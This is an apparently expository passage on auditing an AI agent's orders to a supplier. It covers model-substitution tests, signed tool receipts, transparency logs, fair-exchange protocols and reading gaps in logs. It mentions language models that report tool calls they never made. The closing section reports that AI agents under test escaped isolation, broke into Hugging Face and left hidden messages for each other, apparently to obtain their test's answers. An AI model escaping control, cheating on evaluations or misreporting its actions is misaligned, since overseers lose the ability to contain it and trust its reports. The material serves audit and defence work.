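Detecting rare faults takes many calls. If the supplier duplicates one order in 500, a hundred test orders have only an 18% chance of including a duplicate (1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰). If 300 test orders all come out right, the buyer can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of orders go wrong, because at a 1% fault rate all 300 would come out right only about 5% of the time.

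A test account may also run on a separate copy of the supplier's system, so its results may not apply to the live one. The buyer should therefore compare its 1,000 real orders with the deliveries and the bank statement as well. Those orders went through the live system, and they are a larger sample than most test programmes could afford.

The buyer can plant data by giving the supplier a contact address that the buyer uses nowhere else, such as a random string at its own e-mail domain. If an unrelated company writes to that address, the data has left the supplier, either because the supplier passed it on or because someone stole it. Using a new address each month would also narrow down when this happened.

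The buyer has to rule out other explanations first:

- The supplier's terms may allow it to give the address to its carrier, which might be the source. A second planted value in a field that the carrier doesn't need helps to separate the two.
- A spammer may have guessed the address. The buyer can set up similar addresses that it gives to nobody and watch whether they receive mail too.
- The leak may be in the buyer's own systems. It should store the address in as few places as possible and send it only in calls to this supplier.

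An empty mailbox is very little evidence that the address stayed private, because a company that obtained it might analyse or sell it without writing to it. Planted data also can't show whether the supplier deleted the address after two years. The copies that postmark-mcp sent to its developer would have been just as hard to detect this way, since a thief who only reads stolen e-mail leaves no trace in a mailbox.

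### Testing for a substituted language model

Some services sell the output of a language model. Suppose the buyer's agent runs on a model that another company serves through an API under the name Model A. The company could save money by substituting a smaller model or a compressed version of Model A, and the answers would still look normal. The model name in each response is only the company's claim. Asking the model what it is doesn't help either, because models can get their own names wrong.

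A statistical test compares answers from the API with reference answers. If the developer of Model A has published its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), the buyer can run its own copy to produce the reference answers. Otherwise, the buyer can use answers it saved from the API earlier, but then the test can detect only a change, not whether the original answers came from Model A. Both sets of answers have to come from the same prompts and settings. The test needs many answers because a model's output is partly random, so two answers can differ even if nothing has changed.

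The simplest version uses one prompt with a short answer, such as "Name a colour." Suppose Model A says "blue" 70% of the time and the substitute says it 60% of the time. The buyer wants a false alarm rate of 5% and an 80% chance of detecting the substitution. The number of answers it needs from each side is approximately

**n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²**

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares of "blue", 1.96 corresponds to the 5% false alarm rate and 0.84 to the 80% chance of detection. With 0.7 and 0.6, n is about 350. The number rises steeply as the models become more alike:

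| "Blue" from the API, against 70% from the reference | Answers needed from each side |
|---|---|
| 50% | About 90 |
| 60% | About 350 |
| 65% | About 1,370 |
| 69% | About 33,000 |

The last row shows the case where the company sends only every tenth request to the substitute that says "blue" 60% of the time. The difference is a tenth as large, so the test needs nearly a hundred times as many answers.

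Using many prompts makes it more likely that at least one separates the two models, but also produces more false alarms. With 20 prompts and a separate 5% test for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64% even if the company is honest. The buyer should combine the results into a single test or use a stricter threshold for each prompt. Repeated testing has the same problem. For an honest company, a daily test with a 5% false alarm rate would produce about 12 false alarms in 250 working days. Lowering the rate to 0.1% reduces that to about one in four years, but raises the number of answers needed in the 60% case from 350 to about 770 a day.

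A positive result shows that the answers differ but doesn't show why. The company may have changed the hidden instructions it adds to each prompt, or the numerical precision of its hardware, without replacing the model. Whether such a change breaks the contract depends on how precisely the contract defines Model A.

A dishonest company could also recognise the test. If the same question about colours arrives 350 times in an hour, the company can send those requests to the real Model A and everything else to the cheaper one. The buyer can make this harder by taking test prompts from ordinary work and spreading them over several weeks, although that delays the result. Even a well-hidden test only covers the service's behaviour over a period, so an auditor can't use it to determine which model chose the brake discs at 10:04.

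## Obtaining signed receipts from the service

Evidence about a particular call has to come from a record that someone made at the time. If the supplier denies accepting order 88120, the buyer's log won't settle the dispute, even if the buyer signed it. A receipt is a signed statement about a call. It is evidence only against the party that signed it and those who couldn't have forged the signature.

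### Runtime, gateway or service as signer

The agent's runtime is the easiest place to add signatures. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) uses them to catch language models that report tool calls they never made or misstate the results. In its system, NabaOS, the runtime carries out each call and stores a signed receipt with the tool's name, hashes of the input and output, the number of results and a few key facts. The model gets the output and the receipt's identifier, but not the signing key. If the agent tells the purchasing manager that it has ordered discs for Branch 12 without calling create_order, it has no genuine receipt to cite.

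Basu tested NabaOS on 1,800 constructed scenarios, 1,200 of which contained a planted error. NabaOS found 91% of the errors and raised false alarms on 4% of the clean scenarios. Real agents may make subtler errors than the planted ones.

These receipts wouldn't convince the supplier, because anyone who can verify one can also forge one. The runtime signs them with an HMAC, a hash that mixes in a secret key, and checking an HMAC takes the same key as making one. The published formula for the signature covers the identifier, the tool's name, the two hashes and the time, but not the number of results, although Basu writes that changing this number would invalidate the signature. An auditor should therefore recount the results from the saved output.

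A genuine receipt can also end up attached to the wrong claim. For example, the agent might tell the manager that the branches may cancel within an hour and cite the morning's description, although it was working from the afternoon's. *Actions with Receipts* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) hashes together the exact words of a claim, the passage it cites, the version of the source and the sequence of events. Its checker detected 1,275 of 1,280 swaps between records. A citation and a separate trace exposed only 18% of the swaps in which a claim had been moved to another record. But the method relies on an honest recorder, and an intact receipt doesn't show that the passage supports the claim. A simple word-overlap test for support accepted all 16 misleading claims that the researchers wrote to defeat it.

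A gateway's signature protects against more, because the agent doesn't have the gateway's key and can't forge an entry even if an attacker controls it. But the operator has the key and can forge entries. For example, a software company that rents out an agent could sign a record of an order for two discs when the agent ordered two hundred, and its customer would see a valid signature.

Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, therefore has the called service sign.

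| Signer | Whose dishonesty the receipt defeats | Who can still deceive the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's runtime | A language model that invents a call or misreports a result | Whoever controls the runtime or its key, and the supplier |
| Operator's gateway | An agent that tampers with its own records | The operator, and the supplier |
| Called service | The agent and its operator | The supplier |

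Figuera designed the scheme for owners who can't trust the operator of their agent. The repair shops run their own agent, so the scheme helps them in a different way, by giving them the supplier's signed account of what happened. To disown a receipt for order 88120, the supplier would have to claim that someone stole its key.

According to Figuera, none of seven comparable systems has the receiving service sign. At least one entry in that comparison is doubtful, because the table lists "no" for Signet, an open-source project, but the same paper describes Signet's MCP server as holding its own key and signing its responses.

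### Sello, step by step

The protocol is called Sello, and it starts before the first call. The buyer creates a pair of encryption keys and keeps the private one. The issuer of the agent's access token writes the buyer's public key into the token and signs the whole. In simplified form:

```json
{
  "sub": "stock-agent",
  "owner_hpke_pk": "pM7vQ2...",
  "sello_logs": ["log1.example"]
}
```

The supplier needs this key because it has no other reliable way to learn who owns the agent and how to encrypt something for that owner. If the agent sent a key with its order, an attacker controlling the agent could substitute a different one. Changing the key inside the token, however, would invalidate the issuer's signature.

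For the order of 10:04, the supplier's server then does the following:

1. It checks the token's signature.
2. It carries out the order, or refuses it.
3. It writes the body of the receipt.
4. It encrypts the body with the buyer's public key.
5. It signs the encrypted body, together with a short readable header, with its own key.
6. It sends the result to a transparency log that the token names.
7. It gets back a proof that the log has included the entry.

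The body might look like this, converted from Sello's compact binary format:

```json
{
  "agent-identifier": "agent-7be2...",
  "action-type": "tools/call",
  "action-input-hash": "sha256:70de...",
  "action-output-hash": "sha256:e882...",
  "result-status": "success",
  "timestamp": "2026-11-24T09:04:08Z"
}
```

If the buyer saved the answer "Order 88120 created" and its hash matches the one in the receipt, the supplier has in effect signed that answer. The draft's example action type, `tools/call`, doesn't name the tool, so the supplier should write `tools/call create_order` instead.

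The header stays readable so that the buyer can find the receipt. It contains a reference to the supplier's signing key, the address of the log and the SHA-256 hash of the token. To collect the day's receipts, the buyer hashes its token and searches the log for every entry with that hash. For each entry, the buyer checks the log's address and the proof of inclusion, looks up the supplier's public key in a registry, verifies the signature and decrypts the body. The buyer has to keep every token it uses, or at least the token's hash, because it needs the hash to search the log.

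Because the supplier encrypts the body, outsiders can't test guesses against its hashes. The encryption also prevents an auditor from reading the receipts without help. The buyer could decrypt them and hand over the text, but the auditor would then have to trust the buyer's copy. Giving the auditor the private key would expose every receipt. Figuera sketches a future version in which the service also encrypts each receipt for a second reader, such as a regulator.

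The token's issuer has a small part in the steps, but it can control who receives the receipts. If a software company both runs the agent and issues its tokens, it can put its own encryption key into them and receive the receipts instead of its customer. An owner who distrusts the operator therefore needs someone else to issue the tokens.

### The transparency log and its clock

A log of this kind arranges its entries in a Merkle tree, which is a tree of hashes. With four receipts, the log computes a hash of each, h₁ to h₄, then hashes them in pairs, and then hashes the two results together:

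**root = H( H(h₁, h₂), H(h₃, h₄) )**

To prove that the third receipt is in the log, the log's operator supplies an inclusion proof, which here consists of h₄ and H(h₁, h₂). The buyer hashes its receipt, combines the result with those two values and checks that the final hash matches the published root. The proof stays short as the log grows, with ten hashes for 1,000 entries and 30 for a billion.

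The log's operator could still show one root to the buyer and another to the supplier. Independent witnesses make this difficult by signing each new root, so that everyone can check they have the same one.

Kuehlewind and Birkholz distinguish this kind of evidence from attestation, which is evidence about the machine and software that produced a record. An auditor uses attestation to judge whether a record is authentic and a transparency log to establish that it existed by a certain time, but a record with both can still be false.

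Sello uses the log's clock to deal with stolen keys. Suppose a thief copies the supplier's signing key at 11:00, the supplier notices, and the key registry lists the key as revoked from 14:00. At 16:00 the thief signs a false receipt and dates it 10:04. Under Figuera's rule, the buyer goes by the time the log recorded the entry, which was 16:00, and rejects the receipt. If the buyer went by the date inside the receipt, it would accept the forgery, because the key was still valid at 10:04. The supplier's genuine receipts from the morning remain valid.

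Forgeries that the thief logged between 11:00 and 14:00 remain valid too. Moving the revocation back to 11:00 would exclude them, but at 125 calls an hour it would also void 375 genuine receipts. A supplier could even disown genuine receipts by reporting a theft that never happened. The registry operator therefore needs a rule for who may set the revocation time and on what evidence. The supplier also has to log its receipts promptly. If it answers a call at 13:58 but the receipt doesn't reach the log until 14:02, the buyer will reject a genuine receipt.

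Standards exist for such logs, but not yet for agents' receipts. The IETF's working group on Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (SCITT) published *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) as a standard in June 2026. In this architecture, an issuer signs a statement, and a log registers it and returns a signed proof of registration. SCITT calls this proof a receipt, but it is different from a Sello receipt, which the supplier signs instead of the log.

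*Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)*, the IETF working group's document list, included 39 related drafts in November 2026. More than a dozen concern records of what AI agents do, but none of these is a working-group document. The group's own documents cover the architecture, the interface to a log and proof formats. Sello uses the same signature format as SCITT, which would make a later move to SCITT easier, but a supplier that adopts any agent receipt today is choosing among competing proposals.

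### What 1,000 receipts would cost

Figuera measured the overhead of the cryptography with the reference software. A receipt is 467 bytes regardless of the size of the order, since the body contains only hashes. Creating one takes about 0.45 milliseconds of computing time, and verifying one takes about 0.28.

| | One call | The buyer's 1,000 calls |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | 467 bytes | 467 kilobytes |
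| Supplier's computing time | 0.45 ms | 0.45 seconds |
| Buyer's computing time | 0.28 ms | 0.28 seconds |

At one call every 29 seconds, neither company would notice the load. Even if the true figures were ten times as high, computing time would be no reason to refuse receipts.

The measurements come from one laptop, an Apple M2 in everyday use, with a mock log running inside the same program. They therefore leave out the trip across the network and the time a public log takes to add an entry, which might matter more. The supplier can spare the agent this delay by answering first and logging the receipt afterwards, but the buyer then has an answer without a receipt for a while.

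Sello's security claims have been tested less than its speed. Figuera, an independent researcher and the paper's only author, calls the security analysis informal, and the published version is a draft. According to the draft, no services issue Sello receipts in 2026.

### Adding the description in force

A Sello receipt identifies the supplier's key, the token and the two texts that the companies exchanged. It doesn't identify the service description under which the call took place. The supplier could add that in `service-defined-fields`, an optional part of the body with no fixed content. The fields below are a suggestion for the example and aren't part of Sello:

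```json
"service-defined-fields": {
  "description-hash": "sha256:9f3a...",
  "terms-hash": "sha256:c41b...",
  "traceparent": "00-a1f04c7e92d35b6887e0c4419d2f6b3e-5d8c01b7e94a2f63-01",
  "order-number": "88120",
  "amount-charged": "84.00 EUR"
}
```

These five fields would add a little over 200 bytes to each receipt. For `description-hash`, the supplier would hash the create_order definition its server was publishing when the call arrived. Both companies would have to use the same canonical form.

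Including the description's hash in each receipt would close the gap that periodic fetching left for calls 601 to 700. The buyer's client could compare that hash with the hash of the text its agent is using. The two would differ on the first receipt after the change at noon, and the client could fetch the new description before placing another order. The supplier might enter a false hash, but the buyer would find the mismatch the same day, while both companies still have their records.

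The trace identifier ties each receipt to one entry in the gateway's log. The last two fields let the buyer check a reported "success" against its bank statement.

### What a valid receipt doesn't prove

The supplier can sign a false figure, and the proof of inclusion will still verify. But the supplier can't change that figure after the bank statement contradicts it.

**Completeness.** Suppose the supplier logs 1,000 receipts and a search returns 940. All 940 pass every check, and nothing in them points to the other 60. Figuera gives three ways this can happen:

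- The log's operator holds entries back.
- The search index misses entries that are in the tree. Sigstore Rekor, the public log that the first version of Sello uses, doesn't index arbitrary header values, so a search by token may need extra software.
- The buyer searches one log while the supplier used another.

The buyer could download the whole log and search it locally. This takes effort, but it prevents the log's operator from withholding entries. The buyer could also ask the supplier to use several independent logs, or choose a log that signs its search results as complete, which the first version of Sello does not do. None of these measures produces a receipt for a call that never reached the supplier or for an action the agent took without calling a service.

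The supplier can replay an event by encrypting and signing it a second time. The encryption uses fresh random values, so the new receipt looks different, but it records an order that the buyer never placed. Sello has the buyer treat receipts as one event if they share the signing key, the token, the action type, both hashes and the time to the second. The supplier writes the time, so it can avoid this rule by adding one second. The trace identifier is a better test because two receipts with the same span ID can't belong to separate requests from the gateway.

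**Collusion.** A supplier and an operator who work together can produce receipts for anything. Figuera suggests looking for receipts from other services, since a real action often involves several. This helps less in the example because the supplier's server calls the payment company with the supplier's own credential. Under Sello, the payment company would therefore encrypt its receipt for the supplier, and the buyer would get a copy only if the supplier passed one on.

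**Privacy.** Anyone can read the headers in a public log. If the agent uses one token all day, a competitor can see that one of the supplier's customers made 1,000 calls. Any company that has received the token can also compute its hash and see which other services the agent used it with. As with trace identifiers, the buyer can limit this by using a separate token for each supplier. It should also replace each token often.

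### Why one side has to go first

In Sello, the supplier carries out the order in the second step and signs the receipt in the fifth. It can stop between these steps, leaving the buyer's order in its database but no receipt in the log. Signing first would not solve the problem, because the supplier could then stop after signing for an order it had not carried out.

Computer scientists call this problem fair exchange. In *Fair Exchange*, Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner describe two parties that each hold an electronic item and want the other's. A protocol is fair if an honest party never ends up worse off, whatever the other does. The protocol should also succeed when both parties are honest, and it should always end for an honest party.

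In 1980, Shimon Even and Yacov Yacobi proved that no protocol can guarantee this to two parties who distrust each other unless a trusted third party takes part. The proof, as Pagnia and colleagues outline it, is short:

1. Assume that a fair protocol exists without a third party, and that it runs in rounds of messages.
2. There must be a round n in which the buyer first has enough information to obtain the supplier's item. After round n − 1 it didn't.
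3. The supplier doesn't trust the buyer, so it takes part in round n only if it already got the buyer's item in some earlier round n′.
4. The supplier could therefore have stopped after round n′ with both items, which contradicts the assumption that the protocol is fair.

The proof treats the items as indivisible. Even, Goldreich and Lempel (1985), in *A Randomized Protocol for Signing Contracts*, state the result for protocols in which a single message lets a party who knew nothing of the other's signature compute all of it. They avoid this by releasing secrets one bit at a time. If one party stops early, the honest party is at most about one bit behind, so it can expect to need at most about twice as much computing as the other to finish.

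This method is approximately fair, but only if both parties have similar computing power, which a chain of repair shops and a large supplier may not have. It is also slow, because with 128-bit secrets each order would need 128 rounds of messages, or 128,000 for the day.

Garbinato and Rickebusch (2010) also proved that fair exchange has no solution without a process that everyone trusts beforehand, even in a synchronous network, where messages arrive within a known time. *Two Party Fair Exchange* (Dalton, Thomas and Cheung, 2023), a preprint, challenges the accepted view that a third party is needed. Its claim contradicts several proofs, so two companies would be unwise to rely on it for their evidence until others have confirmed it.

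Weak fairness may be enough for an audit. Under weak fairness, a party can lose out, but it keeps proof that it followed the protocol, which it can take to court. Pagnia and colleagues point out that lawsuits are expensive and that courts may not accept such a proof, so they prefer protocols that repair the damage themselves. Those protocols need a third party that behaves in a way both companies know in advance, stores its data permanently and eventually answers every request.

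In "optimistic" protocols, the two parties deal with each other directly and call on the third party only when something goes wrong. *A fair protocol for signing contracts* describes a judge who never has to act if both parties are honest, and who otherwise rules by a simple computation without any record of earlier cases.

### Zhou and Gollmann's protocol

A non-repudiation protocol gives each party evidence that the other took part. Zhou and Gollmann (1996), in *A fair non-repudiation protocol*, published one that uses a third party but gives it very little to do. Bella and Paulson, in *Mechanical Proofs about a Non-Repudiation Protocol*, set out its five steps. Applied to the order of 10:04, they are:

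1. The buyer encrypts the order with a fresh key K and sends the supplier the encrypted order C, a label L for this exchange, and a signature on both.
2. The supplier, which can't read C yet, signs an acknowledgement for the exchange with label L and returns it.
3. The buyer sends K and L, with a signature, to the third party.
4. The third party signs a confirmation that K belongs to L and places it in a public directory. The supplier fetches it and decrypts the order.
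5. The buyer fetches the same confirmation.

If the supplier refuses to sign in step 2, the buyer withholds K and the supplier can't read the text it received. If the buyer withholds K after getting the acknowledgement, it lacks the confirmation and can't prove that the supplier was able to read anything. Once the third party publishes K, the supplier can read the order and the buyer can complete its proof at the same moment.

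In a dispute, the buyer shows a judge the supplier's acknowledgement and the third party's confirmation. The supplier can show the buyer's signature from step 1 and the same confirmation to prove that the buyer sent the order. The judge needs no record of the network traffic. The buyer's proof is slightly weaker because it shows that the supplier could fetch the key, not that it did. Zhou and Gollmann argue that the supplier has a reason to fetch the key, because it can't win a dispute without the confirmation.

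Bella and Paulson checked this reasoning with Isabelle, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. They modelled every sequence of messages that the protocol allows, with any number of participants who may abandon an exchange at any point. In that model, each piece of evidence can exist only if the matching event took place. They add that a judge would have to weigh whether the model is too abstract. They first assume that nobody can interfere with access to the public directory, then relax this assumption in a second analysis that includes an attacker.

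For the buyer's 1,000 orders, the third party would receive 1,000 keys and answer 2,000 requests for confirmations. *Efficient non-repudiation protocol* (Zhou and Gollmann, 1997) reduces this work with a variant in which the third party steps in only when one side can't get its evidence from the other. If that happened with ten of the orders, the third party would handle ten cases.

Both companies would also have to change their software. In an ordinary MCP call, the supplier's server can read the order as soon as it arrives, without signing anything first. Under the 1996 protocol, it would have to accept an encrypted order, acknowledge it and then fetch the key.

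A Sello log can't replace the third party in this protocol. The log stores what the supplier chooses to send and withholds nothing from either side, whereas Zhou and Gollmann's third party controls when the supplier gets the key. Neither has access to the supplier's database. The third party can help the buyer prove that the supplier was able to read an order for Branch 12, but the buyer still needs the parcel, the bank statement or a signed answer to show what the supplier did with the order.

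## When the provider withholds, loses or falsifies its records

A supplier that never agreed to keep records or hand them over can leave an auditor with only the buyer's records. Kuehlewind and Birkholz admit, as they did in their May version, that their audit architecture doesn't solve the problem of a hostile service that refuses to record what happened at its boundary, the point where a request takes effect. This gap weakens the whole design, which only partly trusts the store of audit records and relies on the service's independent records to back it up. If the parts supplier refuses to keep records, the buyer's log of 1,000 orders has no independent records from the supplier to support it.

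### Which conclusions depend on the supplier

| Conclusion | Evidence without the supplier's records | What the supplier's records would add |
|---|---|---|
| The agent ordered one set of discs at 10:04 | The gateway's entry | Confirmation from a company other than the buyer |
| The description allowed cancellation within an hour | The saved text and its hash | The time at which the supplier stopped publishing that text |
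| The order led to one parcel and one charge | Delivery notes and the bank statement | Which request caused which order and which charge |
| Nobody else used the buyer's credential | Only the absence of unexplained parcels and charges | A list of every request made with that credential |
| The supplier deleted the delivery address | None | An entry for the deletion, which is still only the supplier's claim |

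The evidence in the middle column is probably enough for the purchasing manager, since the gateway records and the bank statement show whether the agent kept to its €90 limit. An outsider will find it less convincing, because the buyer produced the gateway records itself.

The loss is greater when several agents pass a task along. Kuehlewind and Birkholz give the example of a user who asks for a cheap flight and gets a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. The user's agent had passed the request to a booking agency's agent, which passed it to an airline's. If the agency withholds its records, the user can show what the first agent asked for and which ticket arrived, but not whether the agency or the airline made the mistake.

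### What each failure looks like from outside

An auditor usually has to infer a failure from a refusal, a gap or a contradiction, each of which can have an innocent cause.

| Failure | What the auditor sees | Innocent explanation that looks the same | What would tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| No records kept | "We don't log individual calls" | The supplier's software never had logging switched on | Whether the supplier's support staff can look up a call from last week |
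| Records expired | Nothing before a certain date | Routine deletion after 90 days | Whether entries from the days before and after are gone too |
| Access refused | A refusal, or no reply | The log contains other customers' data | Whether the supplier accepts a request limited to the buyer's own entries |
| Selective disclosure | An orderly log that lacks some known calls | One machine's log never reached the export | Whether the gaps follow machines and times, or the content of the orders |
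| False records | An entry that contradicts other evidence | A software error, or a different unit or time zone | An older copy, and whether harmless entries contain the same error |
| Vanished provider | A dead address and returned letters | The company has moved or has a new name | The company register, and any administrator or successor that holds the data |
| Hidden subcontractor | A complete log that lacks the step in dispute | The supplier regards the other company as part of its own equipment | The payee on the bank statement, the sender on the parcel, the list of partners in the supplier's terms |
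| Collusion with the operator | Two logs that agree perfectly | Both companies are honest | Records from a company outside the arrangement |

Suppose the supplier deletes log entries after 90 days and the auditor asks on day 95 about the orders of 24 November. Routine deletion is the likely cause if the entries for 23 and 25 November are also gone, but not if only the 24th is missing. Even routine deletion may look bad if the buyer complained on day 60, because the supplier had a month to save the entries. The buyer should ask the supplier in writing to preserve them as soon as a dispute begins.

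**Refusals.** If a provider refuses to share logs because they might expose other customers, the auditor can ask only for entries under the buyer's own credential and supply a list of 1,000 trace identifiers. A provider that still refuses has to give a different reason. The auditor should record the refusal with its date and wording. Kuehlewind and Birkholz treat missing evidence about the machine that produced a record as worth recording, and a missing log is worth recording too.

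A software error usually affects entries whether or not they make the supplier look bad, whereas a falsified log tends to err in the supplier's favour. Auditors should also be careful when two exports of the same log differ, because an honest company corrects mistakes too. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* says of the companies' published accounts of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face that a dated correction preserves what a company knew and why it changed its account, and that the failure would be to change a claim silently. An auditor can apply the same standard to a supplier's log by asking for the date of each correction and the original entry.

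**Subcontractors.** The buyer knows about the payment company, but the supplier might also send orders to a warehouse firm the buyer has never heard of. If Branch 12 gets the wrong discs, the supplier's log may accurately show that it passed on the right part number. The warehouse firm has the missing record, but the buyer can't ask for it without knowing the firm exists.

**Collusion.** The repair shops run their own agent, so collusion would need a different arrangement, such as a rented agent whose operator and supplier invent orders and share the payments. A perfect match between the logs is weak evidence of collusion. If four requests in 1,000 normally get lost, a day of 1,000 requests with no losses has a probability of 0.996¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 2%. One such day may be luck, but a month of them would need an explanation. Careful colluders would avoid this pattern by inventing some lost requests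 too.

Even an honest provider can record only the calls an agent makes to it, not what the agent does elsewhere. To address this gap, Figuera suggests that agents could call certain services at regular intervals, as a heartbeat. A missed call would show that something had stopped, but an agent could keep making these calls while working elsewhere.

### Reading the 15 and the 6

The join of the two logs left 15 gateway entries without a supplier entry and six supplier entries without a gateway entry. Suppose that a closer look gives this result:

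| Entries | What the auditor finds | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| 4 in the gateway's log | No answer before the time limit | The request or the answer got lost |
| 3 in the gateway's log, 3 in the supplier's | The same trace ID but different span IDs | The gateway repeated the request |
| 1 in the gateway's log | The last call of the day | The supplier's clock is fast |
| 7 in the gateway's log | A full answer with an order number | The supplier's export omits the call |
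| 3 in the supplier's log | The buyer's credential but no known trace ID | The call bypassed the gateway, or the gateway didn't log it |

A call can time out because the request fails on the way to the supplier or because the answer fails on the way back. In the second case, the supplier should have an entry. It has none for these four calls, so either the requests never arrived or the supplier left them out of its records. The auditor should look for matching parcels or charges. If there are none, the requests probably never arrived. If a call did lead to a parcel, the supplier must have received the request, and the auditor should count the missing entry as an omission.

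When a call was retried, the gateway gave the second attempt a new span ID but wrote only one line in its log. Comparing the entries again by trace ID alone finds the three pairs and removes six of the 21 unmatched entries. The auditor still has to check the order list for duplicates.

**Clock error.** The supplier exported its entries from 7:00 to 15:00 by its own clock, which runs about 40 seconds fast. The buyer made a call every 28.8 seconds starting at 7:00, and made call 1,000 at 14:59:31. The supplier's clock showed 15:00:11 at that moment, so the export left the call out. Call 999 reached the supplier at 14:59:42 on its clock and was included. An export with an extra hour at each end would have included call 1,000 too.

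**Omission.** The other seven gateway entries matter most. The buyer has an order number for each, so if its log is genuine, the supplier's server received the calls. Five of them fall within the same half hour. The buyer makes about 62 calls in half an hour, so if the supplier spreads them over a dozen machines, each handles about five. One machine that failed to deliver its log would explain these five missing entries. The supplier can support this explanation with an error report from that machine or a matching gap in its entries for other customers.

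The last two omitted calls are both among the ten orders from that day that the buyer disputes. If the supplier had lost two of the 1,000 entries at random, the chance that both concerned disputed orders would be (10 × 9) / (1,000 × 999), or about one in 11,000. Random loss is therefore an unlikely explanation, but this doesn't prove concealment. A server crash during an order could have both spoiled the order and lost its entry, and the buyer would then dispute the same orders that have no record. The auditor should ask whether the server crashed during those two calls.

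**Bypassed calls.** If the supplier recorded the network address each request came from, it can help explain its three extra entries. If a request came from the gateway's own address, the gateway failed to log the call, so the omission is the buyer's. Another address in the buyer's network might belong to a programmer who tested the tool with a copy of the credential. An unknown address suggests a stolen credential, and the auditor should find out where the parcels went. The supplier may also have invented the orders, in which case there may be charges without parcels. If the supplier didn't store the addresses, the auditor may have only the parcels and the bank statement as evidence.

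The retries and the clock explain seven of the 21 entries. There is no sign that four of the calls arrived, five entries probably went missing with one machine's log, and three depend on the network addresses. The audit report should list the two disputed orders as unexplained.

### How many known calls reveal an omission

An auditor who has the complete gateway log can compare every call. An auditor of a rented agent may not get that log, and may know of only some calls, for example from delivery notes that the branches kept. If the supplier's log lacks a share p of all calls, chosen at random, and the auditor independently knows of n calls, the chance of finding at least one omission is

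**1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

If a fraction p of the records is missing at random, each call the auditor knows about has a 1 − p chance of being in the log. The auditor misses the gap only if all n known calls are there, so the chance of finding it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With 1.5% of the records missing and 200 known calls, that chance is 1 − 0.985²⁰⁰, or about 95%.

| Calls the auditor knows of | Chance of finding an omission if 1.5% are missing |
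|---|---|
| 50 | 53% |
| 100 | 78% |
| 200 | 95% |
| 300 | 99% |

An auditor needs about 3/p known calls for a 95% chance of finding at least one missing record, assuming the provider omits each record independently with probability p. If exactly 15 of 1,000 records are missing, 200 known calls give a slightly better chance, about 97%. Very rare omissions are much harder to find, and if only one record is missing, the auditor needs to know of 950 of the 1,000 calls for a 95% chance.

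The calculation fails when the supplier can predict which calls the auditor knows about. Suppose the supplier charged for 15 orders that it never shipped, then removed them from its log. The auditor's 200 calls come from delivery notes, so each led to a parcel and none can be among the 15. The auditor has no chance of finding an omission, however many delivery notes it collects.

Selective omission doesn't affect the calculation if the auditor draws the 200 calls at random and the supplier doesn't know which they are. However carefully the supplier chooses its 15 omissions, the draw will still include at least one of them about 97% of the time. The auditor should therefore get the supplier's complete log, or at least a hash of it, before revealing the 200 calls. If the supplier sees the list first, it can restore only the missing entries that are on it.

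A random sample has to be drawn from a list, so the auditor again needs the gateway's log. If there is no log, the auditor can gather known calls from several sources that aren't all under the supplier's control, such as delivery notes, bank charges and complaints from the branches. The bank statement would have revealed the 15 charges. The auditor should also check every disputed order instead of a sample, because the supplier has the most reason to lose those records.

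### Gateway captures and the records of others

The buyer can make its captures more convincing by including facts it couldn't have known in advance. Suppose the gateway records "Order 88120 created" at 10:04, and the buyer sends the latest hash of its log to an outside witness at 11:00. Two days later a parcel arrives with 88120 on the label. The buyer could hardly have guessed the number, so it must have had the number by 11:00, probably from the supplier. The match doesn't verify the rest of the supplier's answer, because the buyer could have logged a true order number beside a false price.

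Other companies can fill some of these gaps. The bank records the amount and date of each charge. The carrier records the sender, the delivery time and usually the weight, which can distinguish one set of discs from two. The payment company has the supplier's requests for each charge, though the buyer may not be able to get them. None of these companies received the request to create_order, so an auditor has to infer the order from its effects.

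The break-in at Hugging Face shows how much investigators can learn from such joint evidence. The attackers were AI agents that had escaped from an isolated environment where OpenAI was testing them. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that the company used more than 17,000 recorded events to rebuild the timeline, trace which credentials the attackers had touched and separate real damage from decoys. The company couldn't identify the language model that drove the agents or tell whether another company hosted it.

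OpenAI had the other half of the evidence and didn't recognise it either. According to its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the break-in had affected its data. Two days later, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its own test environment, but at first nothing linked the activity to Hugging Face.

OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their investigations on 20 July without a shared trace identifier. OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account at a third company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and said its own investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same third-party account. Staff at the two companies had to talk to each other and match the credentials, server name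 and account to make a connection that a `traceparent` would have shown in seconds.

Hugging Face published a fuller timeline on 27 July in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). As quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), it covers only the actions that the company was "able to recover", many of them from the agents' own logs on an outside server they had used as a base. The count of 17,600 is therefore a minimum. The 16 July disclosure had described its evidence as the full log of the attacker's actions, but a careful auditor would now take "full" to mean everything the company had found.

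An auditor would also want to reconcile the two companies' timelines. The actions Hugging Face recovered begin at 02:28 UTC on 9 July, but OpenAI says the agents' code first ran on the outside base at 08:30. The companies may have counted different events, such as failed attempts. Hugging Face could only infer that the agents wanted the answers to their test. OpenAI had better evidence of motive because it also held the agents' written reasoning and the messages they had left for each other.

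A third set of records came from a threat-intelligence company, which describes them in SC Media's *Dead drops in public*. Its monitoring had found two public repositories where the agents stored files. The company listed 544 objects and retrieved 510 of them. The upload times span eight hours and 36 minutes, about 8% of a campaign of roughly 108 hours, so the records are detailed for one evening but can't support conclusions about the other days. The company knows that 34 objects are missing because it had a list to compare with, whereas Hugging Face has no such list for the actions it didn't recover.

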